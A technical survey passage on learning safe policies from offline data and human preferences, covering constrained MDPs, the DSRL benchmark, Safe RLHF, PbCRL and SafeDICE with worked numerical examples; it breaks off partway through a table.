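# Learning safe behaviour from offline preferences without a reward model or density-ratio estimation

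## The problem of learning safe behaviour from fixed data and human judgements

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent, usually by trial and error, to choose sequences of actions that collect as much reward as possible. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, with no new interaction. The main reason to learn this way is that new experience can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of medicine and driving, where a half-trained policy cannot be tried out on patients or in traffic.

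Offline safe reinforcement learning also requires the learned policy to avoid harm. Researchers usually assume that the recordings include numbers for reward and for unsafe events. In many real tasks these numbers are missing, and human judgements about the recordings have to replace them. Some methods first use those judgements to estimate something, such as a function that predicts how unsafe an action is, and then derive a policy from the estimate. Direct methods train the policy on the judgements themselves.

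Suppose a company has logs of thousands of car trips. People drove some of them, earlier versions of the company's software drove others, and a few went badly. Each log is a trajectory, a recorded sequence of states (where the car and its neighbours are, how fast they move) and actions (steering, braking). The logs don't include a score for how good the driving was, and a formula for one would be hard to write. But a person who watches recordings of two trips can usually tell which was better, and this judgement is called a preference. A person can also label a single trip, or a contiguous part of one (a segment), as safe or unsafe, which gives a safety label.

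Preferences and safety labels carry different information. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies how labellers' beliefs about an agent affect their answers, using pairs of recorded drives along the same route. In one pair, the car comes up behind a slow vehicle on a single-lane road. In one recording it stays behind, and in the other it overtakes legally and gets further in the same time. A viewer might well call both drives safe, but which one they prefer depends on how much they trust the car to get back into its lane.

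Waymo, the self-driving car company, has published real data of a related kind. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 logged driving segments. For part of the collection, trained raters scored three possible continuations of a critical moment from 0 to 10. They started from 10, took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and treated 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible drive. The continuations came from a model that proposed up to 64 of them, so the raters were judging drives that nobody had driven, whereas people using the archive can judge only what happened.

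### The constrained decision problem

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states and a reward function $r$. Most versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Together, the policy and the transition probabilities determine how often each trajectory occurs.

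A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, adds a cost function $c$ that counts unsafe events. In the driving case the cost might be 1 for every tenth of a second that the car spends within a metre of a cyclist. It also adds a cost limit $\kappa$, the total allowed per episode. In the form that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, the task is

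$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R(\tau)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[C(\tau)\right] \le \kappa,$$

where $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are the total reward and total cost of a trajectory $\tau$.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy that has no unsafe events on nine trips and 100 on the tenth satisfies a limit of 10. Most people would mean something stricter by safe driving. The notation $\tau \sim \pi$ means that both averages are taken over trajectories the new policy would produce, and the dataset contains none of these.

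When human judgements replace numerical rewards and costs, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) defines the problem as a constrained MDP with unknown reward and cost functions, and a dataset of paired segments. Each pair carries a preference, and each segment carries a safety label. The preference concerns only how well the agent does its task, so a labeller may prefer an unsafe segment to a safe one. *SafeMIL* (2025) assumes less information. It uses a limited set of non-preferred demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories marked as behaviour to avoid, and a large unlabelled collection that mixes good and bad behaviour.

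### Why fixed data make the problem hard

The simplest way to use recordings is to copy them with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy $\pi$ by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions, maximising $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the dataset. This needs no reward or cost, but it also imitates any recordings that show behaviour to avoid. *SafeMIL* points out that the resulting policy can then be risky.

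Even with perfect recordings, a cloned policy's errors can compound over long episodes. If the recorded drivers always keep to the middle of the lane and the cloned policy drifts slightly to the right, no recording shows how to steer back, so further errors become more likely. Levine and colleagues give the known bounds for a cloned policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on states like those in the data, over an episode of $H$ steps. The best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\varepsilon$. It would grow only with $H\varepsilon$ if somebody could supply the correct action in the states that the new policy itself reaches. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these terms are 10 mistakes and 0.1, leaving a constant aside.

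This is an instance of distribution shift, in which the policy meets a different distribution of situations from the one it was trained on. Some shift is unavoidable in offline reinforcement learning, because a policy must act differently from the recorded behaviour to do better than it. The algorithm therefore has to predict the results of actions that nobody took. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes the problem worse, because it tends to select actions whose value is overestimated, and such errors are most common where data are scarce. An online agent would discover the error by trying the action, but in offline learning the error remains until deployment.

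Situations that are rare in the data are often the ones that matter for safety. When Waymo's researchers searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations, automatic rules kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Xu and colleagues report that about 0.03 per cent remained after human review. A policy can match logs of ordinary driving very closely and still have almost no training for situations where it could hurt someone.

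The cost limit adds another difficulty because a small estimation error can make the algorithm misjudge whether a policy is within the limit. If the limit is 10 and a policy's true cost is 12 but its estimated cost is 9, the algorithm detects no violation and applies no penalty. Overestimating the cost makes the policy avoid harmless actions. Liu and colleagues found both problems in their experiments. CPQ, a method that estimates future cost, incurred 9.7 and 12.5 times the permitted cost on two tasks with a simulated car. On simulated road driving, it incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward.

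The usual way to limit distribution shift is to keep the new policy close to the policy that collected the data. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) adds this as a second constraint, which bounds the divergence between the two policies. Since the policy that collected the data is generally unknown, the paper replaces it with a reference policy trained by behaviour cloning on the whole dataset. Training starts from this reference policy, and the new policy is kept close to it. This does not guarantee safety, because the reference policy also imitates the unsafe trajectories in the dataset.

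### From other policies' data to a new policy's cost

Any method for this problem has to deal with a constraint on what the new policy will do, using data that show what other policies did. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) addresses this difficulty in driving, where a logged scene gives one reference trajectory and leaves every alternative without a score. It constructs alternatives and runs an automatic evaluator on them. Where no such evaluator exists, a method has to rely on the human judgements and the recordings, and there are three ways of using them.

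A reward model or cost model is a separately trained function that predicts the reward or cost of taking an action in a given state. After training on the human judgements, it can score any action, including ones absent from the recorded data. An ordinary constrained algorithm can then use these scores to search for a policy.

To get from preferences to scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the odds of preferring one item grow exponentially with the difference in score. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training for language models, writes it with the sigmoid function $\sigma$; for two trajectories with scores $r(\tau^+)$ and $r(\tau^-)$ it reads

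$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\big(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-))}}.$$

If the trip behind the slow car scores 3 and the overtaking trip scores 1, the difference of 2 gives odds of $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model predicts that 88 per cent of viewers will prefer the trip behind the slow car. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction, so comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. Comparisons alone can show which trip is best, but not whether even that trip stays within a cost limit. Most methods for safe behaviour therefore also require safety labels or marked bad examples.

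As the previous section described, the weakness of a learned score is that the function returns a number even for a swerve that no driver ever made, and the data contain nothing to check that number against.

Reweighting old behaviour avoids inventing scores for unrecorded actions. It uses the stationary distribution of a policy, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. Write $p_t(s,a)$ for the chance that the car, driven by the policy, is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. Then

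$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Dividing the policy's stationary distribution by that of the data gives the stationary-distribution ratio,

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{D}$ is the stationary distribution of the data. A ratio of 2 means that the new policy would visit the pair twice as often as the recorded drivers did. With the right ratios one can estimate the new policy's cost without running it, by multiplying each recorded cost by $w$ and averaging.

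A road with three states shows how this works. The car starts behind a slow vehicle and either waits or overtakes. If it waits, it arrives at its destination in the next step. If it overtakes, it spends one step in the oncoming lane, then returns and arrives. It stays parked at the destination. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The recorded drivers overtook half the time, and the new policy would overtake one time in ten.

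| State and action | Stationary distribution, data | Stationary distribution, new policy | Stationary-distribution ratio | Policy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the slow car: wait | 0.050 | 0.090 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Behind the slow car: overtake | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| In the oncoming lane: return | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Arrived: stay parked | 0.855 | 0.891 | 1.04 | 1 |

The value 0.045, for example, is the product of the normalising factor (0.1), one step of discounting (0.9), and the probability of having overtaken (0.5). If each step in the oncoming lane has a cost of 1, the recorded drivers' discounted total cost is $0.045 / 0.1 = 0.45$. Multiplying this by the ratio 0.2 gives the new policy's correct cost, 0.09, without running that policy.

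### Two ratios with similar names

The last column of the table gives the policy ratio, which is the trained policy's probability of an action divided by the reference policy's. The recorded drivers are the reference here. In the oncoming lane both policies return, so the policy ratio is 1. The stationary-distribution ratio for the same state-action pair is 0.2, because the trained policy seldom enters the oncoming lane. When the reference policy is the one that collected the data, the stationary-distribution ratio equals the policy ratio multiplied by how often the trained policy reaches the state relative to the reference policy.

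That extra factor makes the stationary-distribution ratio hard to obtain. Calculating how often a policy reaches a state means adding up every route that leads there, including unrecorded ones, and this requires knowing how the world responds to actions. These transitions are known in the toy example but not on a real road, where the ratio has to be estimated by solving a separate optimisation problem. SafeDICE, which estimates the stationary distribution of the preferred behaviour, is an example from safe imitation. The policy ratio can be calculated directly by giving a recorded state to both policies and dividing the two action probabilities.

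When researchers describe a method as working without density-ratio estimation, they mean the stationary-distribution ratio. Policy ratios appear throughout the direct methods.

Thin coverage also affects the stationary-distribution ratio, which divides by zero where the data contain no visits. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) sets the ratio to zero there by convention, so that the calculation never goes beyond the dataset. This is cautious when rewards are never negative, because unseen rewards count as zero. But unseen costs also count as zero, which is dangerous unless something else keeps the policy away from the unrecorded states.

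A direct method raises the probability of recorded actions in segments that people preferred or called safe, and lowers it for actions in the other segments. The policy ratio makes this compatible with the Bradley-Terry model. Gong and colleagues, in their trajectory classification paper, score a trajectory by adding up the logarithms of its policy ratios, with a scaling factor and a discount. Suppose the policy on the three-state road changes from overtaking half the time to overtaking one time in ten. Without the scaling factor and discount, the waiting trip then scores $\log 1.8 = 0.59$ and the overtaking trip scores $\log 0.2 + \log 1 = -1.61$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference of 2.2 into a probability of 0.9, so training produces this change if nine viewers in ten prefer the waiting trip. The method does not fit a reward to either trip or estimate how often the car would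 be in the oncoming lane.

A direct method avoids training a cost model, but its loss has no term for the new policy's expected cost, which is the quantity the constraint limits. The loss is computed only from recorded segments. In a state without recordings, the policy's behaviour therefore depends on how the network generalises and on what it kept from the reference policy. A cost model can at least estimate the cost there, though the estimate may be wrong.

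### The DSRL benchmark

Most comparisons of these methods on control tasks use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It has more than 75,000 trajectories across 38 tasks in three simulated suites. SafetyGymnasium supplies 21 tasks, in which simple robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, or legged robots run under a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym supplies eight similar tasks with shorter episodes. The remaining nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and combine three kinds of road with three densities of traffic. To collect the trajectories, Liu and colleagues trained agents with several safe reinforcement learning algorithms under different cost limits, pooled the results and thinned out near-duplicates. Later work, such as *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement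 Learning* (2025), still uses all 38 tasks.

Normalised reward rescales a policy's total reward so that 0 is the lowest total on record for the task and 1 is the highest. Normalised cost is the policy's total cost divided by the cost limit, and a policy counts as safe if this is at most 1. Every method trains under three limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites. The published figures are averages over these limits and three random seeds, which can hide violations. For example, normalised costs of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.9 under the three limits average 0.97, which counts as safe even though the policy exceeded the third limit.

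Behaviour cloning gives a baseline on these measures. Liu and colleagues used it to train one policy on all trajectories and another on only those that satisfied the cost limit.

| Suite | All trajectories: reward | All trajectories: cost | Safe trajectories only: reward | Safe trajectories only: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
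| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Filtering the data brings the average cost under the limit in every suite but also lowers reward in every suite, by more than half in MetaDrive. In Liu and colleagues' own results, the filtered clone still exceeds the limit on some tasks, with a cost of 3.38 on one of the circle-driving tasks and 3.25 on a MetaDrive task, although they write that it stays below the threshold across all tasks. Copying only safe trips evidently does not guarantee safe driving, and a more elaborate method has to outperform this simple one to justify its complexity.

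DSRL contains a recorded reward and cost for every step but no human judgements, so researchers who study learning from preferences compute the judgements from these records. For their 2026 experiments, Gong and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of segments per dataset and labelled the segment with the higher recorded reward as preferred. They derived the safety labels from the recorded costs, scaling the limit down to the length of the segment. Under a limit of 20 for 1,000 steps, a segment of 100 steps may have a total cost of at most 2. This is stricter than the original constraint, because a trajectory with a total cost of 5 is safe as a whole but contains an unsafe segment if all of that cost falls within one segment.

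Such labels lack the mistakes and disagreements one would expect from people watching the overtaking pair, so a method that does well with them may do worse with human judgements. There is little evidence on this. Gong and colleagues also collected judgements from people, but only for two scenarios in a highway simulator, an intersection and a U-turn.

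## Safe RLHF: learning a reward model and a cost model first

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method that fits a reward model and a cost model before training a policy. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high scores. *Safe RLHF* added a cost model and a limit on the average cost. The language model is the policy, the user's prompt $x$ takes the place of the state, and the whole answer $y$ takes the place of the action.

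### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

A single preference between two answers combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, clear instructions are more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. A labeller choosing one winner must decide privately how much each quality counts.

In Safe RLHF, labellers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers to a prompt by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. Agreement between labellers was 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference.

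The reward model $r_\phi$ is a neural network with parameters $\phi$ that gives each answer a score. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^+) - r_\phi(x, y^-)\big)\right],$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that labellers found more helpful. This is the Bradley-Terry model turned into a loss, and it is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other.

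Because comparisons leave an added constant open, Safe RLHF uses the safety labels to fix where zero lies on the cost scale. Write $y^h$ for the more harmful answer of a pair and $y^l$ for the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an answer with the label "harmful" and $-1$ for a safe one. The loss for the cost model $c_\psi$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(c_\psi(x, y^h) - c_\psi(x, y^l)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s^h c_\psi(x, y^h)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s^l c_\psi(x, y^l)\big)\right].$$

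The first expectation ranks the pair, and the second pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret a safety label as one more comparison, between the real answer and an imaginary one on the border of safety, with a cost of zero, so the whole loss follows the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose labellers call one answer of a pair harmful and the other safe. The ranking term is 0.13 whether the two answers have costs of 5 and 3 or 1 and −1. But the label terms add up to 3.06 for 5 and 3, almost entirely because the safe answer has a cost of 3, and to only 0.63 for 1 and −1. Training therefore moves the costs towards the second pair of values.

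### The constraint and its multiplier

Ideally no answer would ever have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues write down this condition but then relax it, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce it for every possible answer. They constrain the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c_\psi(x,y)\right] \le \kappa,$$

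where the answers come from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Unlike the costs in DSRL, which count events, these learned costs can be negative, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −3 and ten have a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which satisfies a limit of 0. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their first round of training and a stricter one of −3 afterwards.

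To solve the constrained problem, Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as a price on cost. Let $J_R$ be the average reward and $J_C$ the average cost minus the limit. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\right].$$

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The policy update raises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the multiplier follows the rule

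$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. While the average cost is above the limit, $J_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises, so harm weighs more in the next policy update. Once the average cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness regains weight. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, the step size of the later rounds, an excess of 2 raises $\lambda$ to 1.083, and an average cost 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.923. The step is proportional to $\lambda$, so a small multiplier reacts slowly. At $\lambda = 0.25$, an excess of 2 raises it only to 0.255.

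Dai and colleagues compared this rule with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, using the language model GPT-4 as the judge. High and low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value gives much the same trade-off, so the rule probably helps by finding a suitable weight during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless returns to a fixed penalty.

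### Why reinforcement learning needs the models

Each policy update needs new answers from the current policy, and no labeller has seen them. The reward model and the cost model take the labellers' place because they can score any answer immediately. This kind of training needs their scores as the reward to maximise and the cost to constrain.

This also means that Safe RLHF is not offline in the sense that matters for control tasks. The reward and cost models learn from fixed judgements, but the policy produces new behaviour throughout its own training. For a language model, this mostly adds computing time, since nobody acts on a bad answer during training. For a car on the road, trying out new behaviour is the risk that offline learning is meant to avoid.

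*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also points out that Safe RLHF has to train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation. In the original experiment, the reward model and the cost model were each as large as the language model.

### The 2023 experiment and its successors

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023 that gave both harmful and harmless answers. In each of three rounds, the current model answered a set of prompts and labellers judged the answers. The researchers then trained new reward and cost models, then the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to provoke harmful answers from the model and added the prompts that worked to the set.

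On the researchers' own evaluation prompts, labellers flagged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers as harmful, and 2.45 per cent after the third round. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains reflect both the algorithm and three rounds of fresh data, and some of the evaluation prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts. In a narrower comparison, ordinary RLHF used the first round's answers with one overall preference per pair. It improved helpfulness notably, but harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

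The learned models made many mistakes. On test pairs, the cost model ranked the two answers in the same order as the labellers 74 to 76 per cent of the time. The sign of its score matched the safety label for 95.62 per cent of answers in the first round and about 85 per cent in later rounds.

Later work keeps the basic design but changes parts of it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that also take images as input. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with the condition that, at every cost level, the new policy should be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed that level. This makes it harder to offset a few very harmful answers with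 many harmless ones. The paper reports more harmless answers than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, object that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained policy meets its constraint. Their method trains against a pessimistic version of the constraint, then tests the policy on held-out prompts and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 0 and 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2. The 95 per cent upper bound is then about 0.004, so the method returns no policy. The bound accounts only for the chance that the sampled prompts give an unusually low average cost. The costs themselves still come from the learned cost model, so a harmful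 policy can pass if that model underestimates harm.

### How errors in the models reach the policy

A policy trained on learned scores tends to choose behaviour that the models overrate. Suppose 100 manoeuvres all have a true cost of 1, and the cost model's estimates have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true cost, at about 0.5. A policy that minimises estimated cost will keep choosing the manoeuvre with that estimate, even though it is no safer than the others. A wider search makes the underestimate larger, and with 10,000 manoeuvres the lowest estimate would be about 0.23.

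The same thing happens with rewards. Chittepu and colleagues note that researchers have seen answer quality fall when they maximised a learned reward directly. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but the penalty does not correct the models. The multiplier does not correct them either, because it responds to the cost model's output.

In control tasks, small errors also add up. Take an episode of 300 steps with a cost limit of 20, and a cost model that is 0.05 too low at every step. Over the episode the model misses

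$$300 \times 0.05 = 15$$

units of cost. A policy with a predicted cost of 19 appears to be within the limit, so the multiplier falls, while the true cost is 34, or 1.7 times the limit. To stay within the true limit, the policy would need a predicted cost of at most 5. An error of 0.05 sounds small, but a limit of 20 over 300 steps allows an average cost of only 0.067 per step.

The example depends on the error having the same sign at every step. Independent random errors of this size would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically be about $0.05 \times \sqrt{300} = 0.87$. Optimisation reduces this cancellation because it steers the policy towards states where the cost model underestimates the cost.

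Errors in the cost model are less of a problem for a single answer from a language model, because they don't add up over many steps. RLHF usually treats the whole answer as one step, and Safe RLHF's cost model gives one number at the end of the answer and zero before that. The cost model can still misjudge an answer badly, but an error of 0.05 stays 0.05 however long the answer is. Dai and colleagues trained only on single-turn exchanges, and errors would add up again under a limit on the total cost of a long conversation.

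### The offline version for control tasks

To learn from recorded behaviour alone, the two-stage route must use offline reinforcement learning instead of sampling new behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, did this for rewards. Their method starts from recorded trajectories without rewards and asks a person to compare pairs of segments from them. In the version that worked best, it trains several reward networks from different random starting points and next asks about a pair on which the networks disagree. If a fraction $p$ of the networks favours one segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 when nine in ten agree. The learned reward then fills in the missing rewards in the dataset, and an ordinary offline algorithm trains the policy, so neither stage needs contact with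 the environment.

In one test, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. After a small number of comparisons that favoured counter-clockwise movement, the policy learned to circle the whole maze, which no single recording showed. An advantage of the two-stage route is that the reward model scores individual states, so the offline algorithm can join pieces of different recordings into a trajectory that nobody has judged as a whole.

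Shin and colleagues also found that, on many standard offline benchmarks, replacing every reward with zero or a constant produced a policy about as good as the one trained on the true rewards, or better. The quality of the recordings mattered more than the rewards did. A good policy is therefore weak evidence of a good reward model, unless a constant reward fails on that benchmark.

Their method has no safety constraint. An offline counterpart of Safe RLHF would also fit a cost model to safety labels, use it to fill in the missing costs, and pass the data to a constrained offline algorithm. Errors can then enter both in the cost model's scores and in the offline algorithm's predictions of future cost for actions missing from the data. The section on PreSa reports a test of such a variant against a direct method, and a later section covers the theory comparing the two approaches.

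### Learning costs from preferences in 2026

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) applied Safe RLHF's cost loss to control tasks and found that the resulting policies often broke the true limit. The paper attributes this to the shape of the cost distribution. True costs are often heavy-tailed, with a few trajectories having very high totals, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit others soon after. A comparison records which trajectory was worse but not by how much. If the limit is 20, two trajectories with true costs of 25 and 200 only need learned costs above zero, with the second higher than the first. The learned distribution therefore tends to be too symmetric, and its average too low.

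Their method, PbCRL, changes the loss for unsafe trajectories. For a trajectory $\tau$ with learned total cost $\hat C(\tau)$, it replaces $-\log \sigma(\hat C(\tau))$ with

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\big), \qquad \delta > 0.$$

An unsafe trajectory now needs a cost well above $\delta$, not just above zero, to make the loss small. Li and colleagues call the region between zero and $\delta$ a dead zone. If the learned cost is 1, the gradient pushing it up is 0.27 under the old loss and 0.5 with $\delta = 1$. They prove that the new loss gives unsafe trajectories higher costs than the old one does. The proof does not show that the costs become accurate. In their tests, $\delta = 2$ was too large and made the policy too cautious.

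The table gives the true costs of the trained policies on three tasks in which a simulated robot avoids obstacles.

| Task | Cost limit | Training with true costs | Safe RLHF's cost loss | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

Policies trained with Safe RLHF's loss satisfied the learned constraint but violated the real one. The same loss did better on three tasks where a robot runs under a speed limit, with costs of 5.58, 4.91 and 5.89 against a cost limit of 5.

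PbCRL's training is only partly offline. The cost model first learns from a fixed set of preferences and safety labels, but the policy then learns by acting in the simulator, where it receives the true reward. Labellers judge some of the policy's new trajectories, and these labels are used to correct the cost model and adjust $\delta$. When Li and colleagues left out the later labels, the cost rose to 22.70 on the goal task and 37.48 on the pushing task, both above the limit. Part of that excess may come from the constrained algorithm, which slightly exceeded the limit on both tasks even with true costs. Still, a fully offline method would have no new labels for choosing $\delta$, and no way to detect that its policy had moved beyond the data the cost model learned from. The method also assumes that labellers make no mistakes.

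Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, build safety into the reward model and use no separate cost model. They first train a simulator on recorded drives from a car-racing game. A person then drives in the learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately visits unsafe places, such as the grass beside the track. This provides examples of bad driving without any risk. Afterwards, the person views pairs of segments from these drives, labels each segment as safe or unsafe, and gives a preference only if both are safe.

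The answers become target probabilities for the Bradley-Terry model. If one segment is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one has a target of 1. If both are safe, the preferred one has a target of 0.75. If both are unsafe or equally good, each has a target of 0.5. A score difference of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, meets a target of 0.75, but with a target of 1, training keeps increasing the difference. Safety therefore tends to produce larger differences in reward than speed does.

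With 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than a car trained on plain preferences. It also earned less reward than a car trained on plain preferences with ties allowed. Random errors in 60 per cent of the comparisons between two safe segments did limited damage, but the method failed when more than about 15 per cent of the answers were wrong for pairs with an unsafe segment. Human labellers may stay below that error rate, since two labellers disagreed on only 6 of the 293 such pairs they both answered.

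This training happens without contact with the real environment, but it does not use offline reinforcement learning or produce a trained policy. During deployment, the system simulates many random action sequences in the learned simulator, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first few actions, and then plans again. Like policy training, this search can favour sequences whose predicted reward is too high because of errors in the simulator or the reward model. The method also has no cost limit, so a user who wants less driving on grass can change the target probabilities but cannot specify how much is acceptable.

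## SafeDICE: estimating a density ratio to avoid unsafe behaviour

The methods in the previous section need people to judge many segments or answers. SafeDICE needs only a few trajectories marked as behaviour to avoid, and a large unlabelled collection that mixes good and bad behaviour. Nobody has to mark the good examples, and the data contain no rewards or costs. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDICE* that bad examples often accumulate without special effort, as when cars that crash leave recorder data or chatbot users report toxic answers.

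DICE stands for distribution correction estimation, a family of methods that estimate the stationary-distribution ratio from recorded data. SafeDICE clones the unlabelled data, using this ratio to weight each recorded action by how often a safe policy would take it.

### Why maximising the distance from bad behaviour fails

An obvious idea is to train a policy whose behaviour differs as much as possible from the non-preferred demonstrations. Write $d^N$ for the stationary distribution of the non-preferred behaviour. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

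$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi} \,\|\, d^N) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a) \log \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^N(s,a)}.$$

This divergence has no upper bound. It is infinite if the policy ever visits a state-action pair that the bad drivers never visited, because the denominator is then zero. A policy could copy the dangerous driving on 99 trips in 100 and still have an infinite divergence if, on the other trip, it drove into a field that no bad driver had entered.

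With estimated frequencies, the divergence is finite, but it grows as the policy moves to rarer pairs. If a policy spends all its time on one pair, the divergence is 13.8 when the pair's estimated $d^N$ is one in a million and 20.7 when it is one in a billion. Jang and colleagues also consider adding a second term that keeps the policy close to the unlabelled data, but they reject this version because the first term can still grow without limit.

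### Subtracting the bad behaviour

SafeDICE instead works out what the good behaviour in the unlabelled data looks like and imitates that. It assumes that the unlabelled data are a mixture of preferred behaviour, with stationary distribution $d^P$, and non-preferred behaviour:

$$d^U = (1-\alpha)\,d^P + \alpha\, d^N,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of non-preferred behaviour. The unlabelled collection provides samples from $d^U$ and the marked trajectories provide samples from $d^N$. Rearranging gives the distribution to imitate,

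$$d^P = \frac{d^U - \alpha\, d^N}{1-\alpha}.$$

The difficulty is that nobody knows $\alpha$. A value that is too small leaves bad behaviour in the result, and one that is too large makes some frequencies negative. Searching for a good value would mean trying out policies in the real environment. Jang and colleagues therefore take the largest share that one can subtract without making any frequency negative:

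$$\hat\alpha = \min_{s,a} \frac{d^U(s,a)}{d^N(s,a)}.$$

Suppose that driving consists of only three state-action pairs and that the true share of bad behaviour is 0.25.

| State and action | Preferred | Non-preferred | Unlabelled | Unlabelled / non-preferred | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a slow vehicle: wait | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4750 | 4.75 | 0.645 |
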